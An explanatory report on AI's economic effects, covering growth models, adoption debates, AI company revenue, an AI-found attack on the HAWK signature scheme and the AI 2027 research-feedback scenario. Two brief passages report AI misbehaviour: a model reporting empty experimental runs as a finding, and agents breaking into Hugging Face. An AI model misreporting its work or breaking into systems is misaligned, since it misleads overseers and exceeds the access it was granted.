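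In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate how much weak links limit the gains from AI, using an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If AI made software infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, output would still rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3.

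That last figure is low partly because the calculation assumes that every remaining worker and machine stays where it was. On Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, cognitive work employs half of all labour. If those people moved into jobs that AI couldn't do, output would rise by about 48%. The calculation also assumes that no further tasks are automated. Software good enough to run a warehouse robot would automate physical work too, and today's spending on software can't reflect that effect.

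#### What past automation did for growth

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much American growth since 1950 came from automation. They found that machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automating a task therefore raises growth mostly because productivity at that task then improves at the machine's pace. If automation had stopped in 1950, with machines continuing to improve at the tasks they already did, businesses would have lost at least 87% of their TFP growth by 2023, or about one percentage point a year. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarises an earlier version of their work, attributes around half of all past economic growth to automation.

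Measurement is the weakest part of this work. No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in the business sector falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their forecasts depend on this estimate, though the general idea that slow tasks limit growth does not.

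### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Weak links matter most in research, because new ideas drive long-run growth. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data.

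Suppose a laboratory's scientists think of ten promising ideas a month and can test ten. AI raises the number of ideas to 15 but adds no benches or staff, so the laboratory still tests ten and the backlog grows by five a month. The extra ideas have some value if the scientists can pick the best ten to test. They would be worth much more if the laboratory could also run more experiments, so an extra technician or automated bench is now worth more.

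Checking AI's output also takes time. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps just over five. The burden depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system to check a prediction about it. Automated laboratories can do some chemistry, according to the Stanford researcher James Zou, but they are expensive and struggle with work such as animal experiments.

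The survey is good evidence that scientists think the bottleneck is moving, but weaker evidence of how far it has moved. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted keen AI users, and the programmers in METR's study were badly wrong about how much time AI had saved them. A backlog can also grow for other reasons, such as a cut in a laboratory's budget.

Records of what scientists ask AI to do are consistent with the survey. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists spend 28.6% of their research time collecting data, but this accounts for only 11.5% of their sessions with the Claude chatbot. Writing takes 16% of their research time and accounts for 32% of sessions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026) found a similar pattern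 among 1,819 academics who used ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

Anthropic's economists also modelled how this could affect the pace of research. With current abilities, AI would roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If it did every step that isn't physical, output in those fields could rise 15- or 16-fold. They present these as scenarios rather than forecasts. A weak-link model would predict this gap between the two scenarios, because AI has to take over the last few desk tasks before output rises steeply. A field such as cell biology would presumably gain less, because people would still do the laboratory work.

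### How growth could explode

Rich countries' economies grow by only a few percent a year partly because the number of workers grows slowly. AI and robots that did nearly all work would remove that limit. An economy could spend part of its output on making more of them, and they would produce more output to spend.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, review the arguments that AI automation would push economic growth above 30% a year. The first argument combines the feedback from investment with research. Suppose the economy doubles its machines and AI workers. Even with no new ideas, output should roughly double, because the economy could build a second copy of everything it has. But it would also do twice as much research. Based on how hard new ideas have been to find in the past, the extra research would eventually raise productivity by about 25%, so output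 would rise 2.5-fold. Investing the same share of this larger output brings the next doubling sooner, so growth keeps speeding up.

Land and minerals could weaken the feedback, because an economy can't simply build more of them. Let β be the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1% more of everything it *can* build. Growth accelerates if

β + 0.32 > 1

where 0.32 is the contribution from research. So doubling machines and AI workers could raise output by somewhat less than double and growth would still accelerate, as long as β stayed above 0.68. The 0.32 comes from the record of human researchers, however, and it helps only if AI can do the whole of research, including the experiments that scientists are now struggling to keep up with.

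Their second argument needs no new ideas at all. They calculate that growth would pass 30% a year if the cost of building one human-equivalent AI worker were below

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. At an investment rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that enough computing hardware to match a human brain would also cost about $15,000, so growth would only just pass the 30% mark. They left out the cost of robots. If each worker also needed an $80,000 robot body, the economy would have to invest about 73% of its output, which no country does in peacetime. Cheaper chips would help, and AI workers who never leave a desk need no body, but the result shows how much a fast expansion depends on cheap robots.

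The third argument is that automation could cause a burst of growth even if people kept some essential tasks. In the table, automating 90% of tasks raises output 100-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, once workers have moved to the remaining tasks. If that happened over ten years, growth would average 58% a year. If it took more than about 18 years, growth would average less than 30% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation might delay explosive growth from automation but was unlikely to prevent it, because countries would have strong economic and military reasons to use the technology. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". They warned against much confidence in that number, since it applies economic models to conditions that no economist has observed.

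Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the feedback between investment, automation and output, and anyone can adjust the simulation. Investment buys computing and better algorithms, which allow AI to do more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment. As AI takes over the remaining tasks, the economy gradually becomes able to accumulate labour as it does machinery.

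GATE includes weak links, since its tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Users can choose between two extreme assumptions about displaced workers. By default, workers move instantly to whatever tasks remain, which Epoch AI calls relatively aggressive. The alternative, which it calls extremely conservative, is that nobody ever changes occupation. The model also assumes a planner who invests for the good of society as a whole, which probably makes projected growth too fast, although users can partly correct for this. It leaves out any effect of AI on research outside AI itself, which makes projected growth too slow if AI turns out to be good at that research.

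### The last human tasks

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to economists' belief in weak links. This explanation fits many forecasts, but GATE and the Jones and Tonetti model both include weak links. The most important assumption is whether, and how soon, AI and robots will do the last essential human tasks.

In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. If machines can then do every task, incomes become infinite around 2060, which means the model no longer usefully describes the world. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those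 tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year by "introspection".

People who expect faster growth mostly expect those last tasks to be automated sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) assumes earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti do, so it puts growth at 30% a year or more by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), in a review of growth research, describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

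The elasticity also matters, and economists don't know it well. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy, above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. But those estimates measure how easily machines replace workers, not how easily one task replaces another. A carmaker that buys a robot to do a welder's job has replaced labour with capital, but its cars need just as many welds. The estimates may therefore understate the importance of weak links.

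It also matters why a task needs a person. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring an old building, looking after a confused patient at night and playing professional sport. If only people could rewire buildings, a shortage of electricians would hold up new factories, but factories could still be built if only people could play professional football.

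Spending on services performed by people, such as football, could still slow measured GDP growth. Suppose factory output doubles every year, while people spend 95% of their income on such services, whose output doesn't grow. By Hulten's logic, measured growth would be about 5% a year, because factories account for only 5% of spending. A country could therefore have an industrial explosion without 30% GDP growth. Forecasters who want to know how powerful AI-run factories, laboratories or armies might become should look at physical output as well as GDP.

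Current evidence gives good reason to doubt that the last tasks will be automated in the next few years. Robots have barely begun general physical work, and the best AI agents still fail most freelance projects. But this evidence can't show that 3% or 5% of tasks will never be automated. Jones and Tonetti chose 3% to illustrate a possibility, and there is no reliable way to estimate the figure from past automation.

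### What productivity statistics show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Over the full year, it grew 2.4%.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
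| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has clearly recovered from the weak 2010s, but in the most recent year it was only slightly above the long-run average. How much of this growth AI could explain depends on what would have happened without it. AI could explain almost a full percentage point if productivity would have kept growing at 1.5%, which is enough for Aghion and Bunel's estimate, but very little if growth would have returned to 2.2% anyway. The recovery can't all be due to AI, because the current period began almost three years before ChatGPT came out.

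The figures are also too noisy to detect a small effect. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* lowered the number for the same year by 0.3 points, within weeks of the earlier figure. That revision was more than four times the annual effect that Acemoglu predicted. The gain that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues, only about 0.1% a year, is also too small to detect in national statistics.

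Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year. That is unsurprising if AI mainly helps with desk work, but manufacturing productivity has been nearly flat since 2007, so the fall is weak evidence about AI's effects either way.

Workers' share of output was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation could be a cause, because income moves from workers to owners when machines take over tasks. But higher profit margins could also be a cause, and profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7% in a year. In a weak-link economy, better machines also push workers' share up, because people spend more of their money on tasks done by humans as automated tasks get cheaper. A fall in workers' share is therefore worth watching, but it can't show by itself how much work AI has taken over.

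### Could the accounts be hiding the gains?

Weak productivity statistics could understate AI's effect, because many firms may be in the dip of the productivity J-curve, investing in changes that haven't yet raised their output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson show how this affects the statistics in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm that produces $10 million of goods a year moves 5% of its staff to reorganising the business around AI, and production falls to $9.5 million. The staff create $500,000 worth of new procedures, but the accounts don't count these as output, so measured productivity falls by 5%.

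Two years later, the staff are back at their usual work and the new procedures have raised sales to $11 million. Measured productivity has risen 16% from its low point, although the true improvement is only 10%. The accounts understate growth while the firm is investing and overstate it when the investment pays off.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official level if the accounts had counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. This hidden investment is mainly in things like training and redesigned work; the accounts already record spending on data centres and chips.

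But hidden investment lowers measured *growth* only while it is increasing. A firm that spends 5% of its staff time on reorganisation every year has lower measured output, but that output grows at the normal rate. Unrecorded investment in AI could hide a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year for three years only if American firms raised it by about 0.7% of output each year. By the third year, this investment would exceed 2% of output, or roughly $500 billion.

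That seems too much for the way most firms have been using AI. Two-thirds of the AI-using firms in the Census Bureau's study used it only to help people with tasks, which takes little reorganisation. So the J-curve could easily be hiding a gain of one or two tenths of a point, but probably not a boom. If firms start seriously reorganising around agents, measured productivity could look disappointing for several years while the most valuable changes are under way.

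## Whether slow adoption or missing abilities cause the delay

Most firms make light use of AI, perhaps because they are slow to reorganise around tools that already work, or perhaps because the tools cannot do most of what firms need. If slow reorganisation is the cause, better models will change little for years, but if the tools lack key abilities, the delay could end soon after developers supply them.

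Narayanan and Kapoor favour slow adoption as the explanation for the delay, while Patel favours missing abilities. Amodei expects both abilities and adoption to grow exponentially, with adoption at most a few years behind.

### Why organisations might set the pace

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that AI changes the world when people use it, not when researchers invent it. They argue that product development and adoption have speed limits that better models can't remove.

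Practice in the real world is slow and sometimes dangerous. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improve through practice, but that took two decades because developers could safely expand each round of testing only a little beyond the last. Much of the knowledge within a company is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning process in each industry or even each firm. Privacy rules also limit how much one firm's experience can help another.

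People then have to change how they work, which took decades with electricity and computers. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the thesis, explains that these delays could add up because each advance depends on feedback from real use of the previous one. Three rounds of development and use take 24 years if each round takes eight years, however fast the researchers work, but only two years if each takes eight months. The prediction of "decades" therefore depends on how long a round takes, and AI companies now release models several times a year.

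In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view, because they expect slow effects even if abilities advance quickly. This is consistent, but it means that only records of use can test their theory. They also argued that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while the bottlenecks are hard to change. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

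In a November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues still claim that human and organisational change limits the pace more than AI's abilities do. But they are also founding a nonprofit, STABL, partly to study how institutions could change. If such efforts succeed, past delays will be a worse guide to future ones.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that AI is more like smartphones and search engines, which took off in years, than like personal computers. The comparison is fair for personal use but poor for hospitals, because buying a phone didn't require institutional approval. The critique also accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It mainly disagrees with them about how much AI will eventually change.

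### Why slow diffusion might be an excuse

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls slow diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. His argument has four steps:

1. Companies hire strangers all the time, and knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year.
2. An AI with a person's abilities would be easier to take on than a person.
3. Companies would therefore spend trillions of dollars a year on such an AI.
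4. They spend far less, so AI must lack the necessary abilities.

For the first step, Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately if anything new takes decades to integrate. For the second, Patel points out that an AI could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but they could copy a model they had already vetted.

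Patel thinks the main missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that a job contains hundreds of such small tasks, which differ between laboratories and from day to day. He thinks training a model separately for each would cost more than it was worth, whereas a person picks them up from a few corrections.

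Patel's argument gives a good reason to think that today's AI isn't equivalent to a skilled employee. Amodei agrees, and said in his 2026 interview with Patel that he doesn't believe "we're basically at AGI". But the argument applies much less to an AI with, say, 80% of an employee's abilities. A firm would have to divide jobs between that AI and its staff, which is the kind of reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow. Firms will probably get AI like that well before they get a complete substitute for a person.

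### Two fast exponentials

Amodei describes two exponential curves, one for AI's abilities and one for its spread through the economy, which he calls fast but "not infinitely fast". He put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, with a hunch that it would take only one to three. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long.

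Amodei's best evidence about organisations comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer at a large company could install it as easily as one at a startup. But startups adopt such products many months earlier, because a large company has to put them through legal, security and compliance checks, and its leaders have to justify the spending and plan how thousands of developers will get access. Both groups can buy the same model, so its abilities can't explain much of the difference. Amodei gave no figures and has an interest in selling the product. If he is right, large organisations take months longer to adopt easily installed software, which is far short of decades.

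Amodei also disputed that AI needs to learn on the job before it can earn trillions. He said a new engineer might spend six months learning a codebase, while a model can read it into its context window. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of the work's history is written down in one place. This is a strong reply, because a video editor's knowledge of what an audience likes may not be in any file. Fast adoption in software is therefore weak evidence about adoption in many other jobs.

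### How far an AI resembles a new employee

Legal responsibility often differs little between AI agents and human staff. Employers already answer for most of the mistakes their staff make at work, so a company that replaces a clerk with an agent often keeps a liability it already had. The comparison is much weaker in licensed professions, where skilled people also face delays. A surgeon with 20 years' experience abroad can operate perfectly well but can't "integrate immediately" in the United States, where such surgeons have usually had to repeat years of supervised training before practising independently. Where the law requires a licence, an AI with all of a surgeon's abilities would face at least as long a wait.

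Employers can vet AI more cheaply than people, but they have other reasons to trust people more. If a company spends $1 million testing a model and then runs 10,000 copies, vetting costs $100 a copy, much less than recruiting a person. But employers assume that someone who can do the hard parts of a job won't fail at the easy parts. That is fairly safe with people but not with AI. In Epoch AI's trial, GPT-6 Astra ran a sophisticated experiment and then reported empty runs as a finding. Any fault that testing misses will also be in all 10,000 copies. And employees who cheat risk losing their careers, whereas the threat of dismissal gives employers little assurance about a model.

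Access to company systems should get easier as agents learn to use ordinary software. A new employee needs only a laptop and a password, not an engineer to connect them. Amodei said unreliable computer use was one of the obstacles to deployment. He said scores on OSWorld, a test of such skills, had risen from roughly 15% to between 65% and 70% in about 15 months. Firms build special connections for agents that can't reliably use the same screens as their staff, so part of what looks like slow integration is a missing ability. Even an agent that used computers perfectly would still face rules against sending confidential files to an outside company's servers.

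Patel's comparison is most convincing for the first few AI workers. Firms can absorb a few new employees without changing anything else, but a company of 100 people that hired 1,000 more in a month would have to reorganise completely. The economic effects he has in mind would need billions of AI workers, and firms could absorb that many quickly only if AI could also do much of the managing.

Slow adoption and missing abilities are easiest to tell apart in freelancing. Clients already hire strangers online for a single project, give them little access to company systems and judge only the finished work. If AI could do those projects, clients could switch to it without reorganising. But even the best agent tested on the Remote Labor Index by mid-2026 failed about 84% of projects, so missing abilities are the main cause of delay for most of that work.

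### What past technologies can tell us

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag was more than a century for steamships and less than ten years for the internet.

The 45-year average adoption lag is a poor forecast for AI. It includes old inventions and poor countries, and Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies spread faster. The lag also ends when a technology first reaches a country, which for AI has often been the day of release. Firms reorganise after that, so a short lag doesn't guarantee early benefits.

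The history of steam also undermines the idea that slow diffusion and missing abilities are separate explanations. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, an essay from October 2024, notes that Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, but factories took more than fifty years to use engines widely, and ships and trains took about a hundred. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited pumps but not mills. It used so much fuel that it made sense mainly at coal mines, and it was far too heavy to put on wheels. The decades of apparently slow adoption therefore include time when factory owners were reasonably waiting for engineers to supply the missing abilities.

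Organisations contributed more to the delay with electricity, because factories had to change their layout to get its full benefit. An IMF (2025) essay, citing the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, gives another reason for steam's late effect on productivity. The gains came only after 1830, because the industries that used steam were at first too small to raise productivity much across the whole economy. Software is in a similar position today.

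Unlike both technologies, AI can do some of the work of installing itself. Suppose a company needs 20,000 hours of work to connect agents to its systems and rewrite its procedures. Ten people could do this in a year. If approvals and contract negotiations add nine months of waiting, the project takes 21 months. If AI does 80% of the work, the people finish their share in about two and a half months, but with the waiting the project still takes a little under a year, more than half the original time. Further improvement in AI could save at most another two and a half months unless the company also sped up its approvals and negotiations.

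This example supports Amodei's position for ordinary companies, where the waits last months, and Narayanan and Kapoor's position where waits last years, as they can for a drug trial or an airline safety certificate.

### AI companies' revenue as evidence

Patel wrote in December 2025 that AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off" what it would be if their models matched knowledge workers. This was an exaggeration even then. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $29 billion a year, which is about three orders of magnitude less than knowledge workers earn if their wages total $30 trillion.

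| Annual revenue rate | End of 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $20 billion | about $50 billion |
| Anthropic | $9 billion | $81 billion |
| Total | $29 billion | $131 billion |

A run rate scales recent sales up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion after a surge within a single month, according to a company filing described in Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (2026). The filing also warned that growth may slow sharply. Actual sales have grown similarly to the run rate. First-half revenue rose 14-fold, from $1.16 billion in 2025 to $16.3 billion in 2026, according to Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026).

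The gap between combined revenue and $30 trillion has shrunk to a factor of about 230. But wages are too high a benchmark, because competition would push the price of AI labour well below the wages it replaced. An AI that did every hour of knowledge work at a tenth of the wage would bring in $3 trillion, about 23 times what the two companies earn now. Their revenue would reach that level in about two years if it kept growing 4.5-fold a year, or in four and a half years if it only doubled each year.

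Patel expected models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work. The two companies have already passed $100 billion a year, so he seems to have underestimated how fast revenue would grow. His explanation could still be right, because the models also improved enormously during 2026. He can attribute the growth to new abilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that $131 billion is still little compared with the world's wages. Amodei's forecast was the most accurate. He guessed that Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth would slow somewhat in 2026, and by November its revenue rate had risen ninefold.

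OpenAI's revenue figures fit a smooth exponential less well. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* puts the quarterly rise at nearly 50%, and GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) reports that business sales doubled. But the annualized run rate then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. Two months is too short to show a lasting slowdown, and customers may have moved to Anthropic. OpenAI had also cut its top model's token prices by 20%, so it would have to sell 25% more of those tokens to earn the same revenue from them.

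Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's usefulness for other reasons too. It includes subscriptions that replace nobody's work, and it misses any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay. Revenue can also rise without a matching rise in what customers produce, because their agents use more tokens, as spending at the software company studied by He and colleagues showed.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

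| Observation | Whose view it would support |
|---|---|
| AI can do a whole task well and has permission to, but few organisations use it years later | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Use jumps within weeks of a new model's release, at firms that have changed nothing else | Patel |
| Large firms adopt the same model months after small ones | Amodei |
| AI learns on the job as well as people do, but business spending on it barely changes | Narayanan and Kapoor |

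#### A delay that outlasted the missing ability

AI screening for diabetic eye disease comes close to the first observation. IDx-DR performed well in its trial and has been authorized for autonomous use since 2018. Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 American insurance claims for this kind of AI diagnosis by June 2023. Around 38 million Americans have diabetes, and most of them need regular eye exams. The claims data were incomplete, and a specific billing code had existed only since 2021, but even ten times as many claims would have covered less than 1% of those patients.

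This is strong evidence that a delay can continue for years after developers have solved the technical problem. Clinics had to buy cameras, train staff and arrange payment for a system that did one thing. Patel could reply that IDx-DR is a tool, and that his argument concerns AI that could organise all this itself. Such an AI might handle the paperwork, but the clinic would still have to buy the camera.

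#### Uptake that jumped

Before GPT-5 began selecting "thinking" models automatically in 2025, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day, though they were already available. That single product update removed much of the delay in adoption, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that habits take decades to change.

One commenter on the steam engine essay, who runs Gwern.net, describes a similar jump on a small scale. He had been asking artists for quotes on decorative initial letters, and he abandoned the search the same night that image generators became good enough. He was buying a finished product and had no colleagues to persuade, so nothing delayed him once the ability existed.

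The nearest equivalent among businesses came in early 2026, when Anthropic's revenue rate more than tripled in the quarter it released the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Thousands of firms can't have reorganised in three months, so better models are a more likely cause, along with developers discovering what existing models could do. This isn't a clean test, because some customers may have spent 2025 preparing, and revenue figures don't show which firms increased their spending or what else they changed.

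At the software company that He and colleagues studied, everyone had the same models, but AI raised output much less on older codebases. Narayanan and Kapoor would blame the old code, which the firm could tidy up or replace. Patel would say that the AI can't learn to work with messy code as an experienced programmer can. Both descriptions are accurate. The delay could end when the company rewrites its software or when models learn to cope with it, so forecasters should estimate which will happen first.

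#### Deeper use, slower spread

Much of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue growth probably came from existing customers using AI more heavily. Their combined revenue grew about 4.5-fold in roughly a year, while the share of American businesses using AI rose only about 1.4-fold. If all their customers had been American businesses, average spending per user would have more than tripled. The exact ratio is unreliable because many customers are consumers or foreign firms.

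This pattern suggests that each explanation is right about a different part of the delay. Organisations that already use AI can respond to a better model within months, so missing abilities seem to limit them most. The three-quarters of businesses that don't yet use AI have responded much more slowly to the same improvements. Some of them have no use for current models, and others could benefit now but haven't tried. The Census figures don't distinguish between these two groups, so it's unclear how many of these businesses would adopt AI quickly if it could do a whole job.

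## Effects that do not wait for wide adoption

Most paid work has a large effect only when a lot of it is done. An AI that answers a customer's question helps one customer, so it has to answer millions of questions before the effect shows up in national statistics. But some results have their full effect the first time they are achieved, and for those it matters little that three-quarters of American businesses don't yet use AI.

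In July 2026, for example, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that lets a recipient check who sent a message. HAWK's designers had designed it to resist quantum computers, which could break most of today's schemes. They had entered it in a competition to select a US government standard, and it had survived two years of expert review.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found the attack. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave the model advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the key idea, a hidden symmetry in the mathematics behind HAWK, as infeasible, but another found a way to exploit it. The two exchanged messages until they agreed the attack worked. The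 project took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model use.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program should take less than four hours on a single 96-core server. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would have removed much of its appeal. The designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They had known about the attack since June, weeks before the announcement.

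No other company had to buy an agent or reorganise a department for this to happen. The economic effect was small because nobody had deployed HAWK. The case shows that a single AI result can have its full effect almost immediately, but it is weak evidence about how large such effects will be.

### Which results matter once

An agent doesn't have to be reliable to produce a result of this kind. If only one $100,000 attempt in 20 succeeded, each success would cost $2 million, which a government might pay to break a rival's cipher.

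But somebody has to recognise the success. The HAWK attack was easy to check, because anyone can pick a key and see whether the program recovers it. In the same project, Claude found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Nobody can test that attack by running it, since it would need about 2^105 chosen messages. Claude took a week to find it, and two researchers took nearly a month more to become confident it was correct.

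How quickly a result takes effect also depends on what people still have to do after the discovery.

| Result | What remains to be done |
|---|---|
| A flaw in a scheme that nobody uses yet | Experts check it and the designers withdraw the scheme |
| A mathematical proof | Experts or a computer check it |
| A better way to train AI | The developer tests it and uses it in its next model |
| A flaw in widely used software | Attackers can start at once, but every user needs a repaired version |
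| A drug candidate | Trials, approval, manufacturing and prescriptions |

If banks and web browsers had already been using HAWK, defenders would have had to replace it around the world, while attackers would have needed only one working program. Slow diffusion of the replacement would have made the harm worse. With a drug candidate such as rentosertib, by contrast, AI needs to design the molecule only once, but patients get no benefit until the slow steps are finished, and each patient needs a separate supply.

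A better training method is the most important item in the table, because it can help produce further discoveries.

### The laboratory as its own customer

An AI developer can use its strongest model before releasing it. It doesn't have to negotiate a supplier contract or send confidential code to another company. Its staff know how to work with models, and if a model is bad at some part of their research, they can train the next one to be better at it. Most of the obstacles that delay adoption at a hospital or a maker of infusion pumps are therefore small or absent for an AI developer.

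Some obstacles remain. Somebody still has to check the work, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a delay of weeks is short compared with the years that outside firms can take to adopt AI.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how this could lead to very rapid progress:

1. AI agents write the code for experiments, so researchers can test more ideas.
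2. Some of the ideas improve training, so the company gets a better model from the same computing.
3. The company puts the better model to work on its own research, which speeds up again.
4. AI takes over the choice of ideas as well, and the number of human researchers no longer limits progress.

The scenario tracks this process with two milestones. A company has an "Automated Coder" when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a "Superhuman AI Researcher" when, roughly, it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

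Whether the feedback leads to an explosion depends on whether research speeds up faster than the problems get harder. Suppose research is going twice as fast as it used to, so a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes six months. If each such step makes research 1.5 times faster, the next takes four months, the one after that takes less than three, and the total for all future steps never exceeds 18 months. No real process could continue like that forever, but it could go a long way before something stopped it. If each step also needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the two effects cancel and every step takes six months. If each needs twice as much, progress slows down.

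Lifland and Kokotajlo have changed their view of how soon this could happen several times. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, that transition would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By April, coding agents had improved faster than they expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

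Those forecasts relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without its engineers. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that horizon from three years to one, at an 80% success rate. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up engineers inside AI companies. This speedup is closer to what drives the feedback, but outsiders can rarely observe it.

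### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence about the feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

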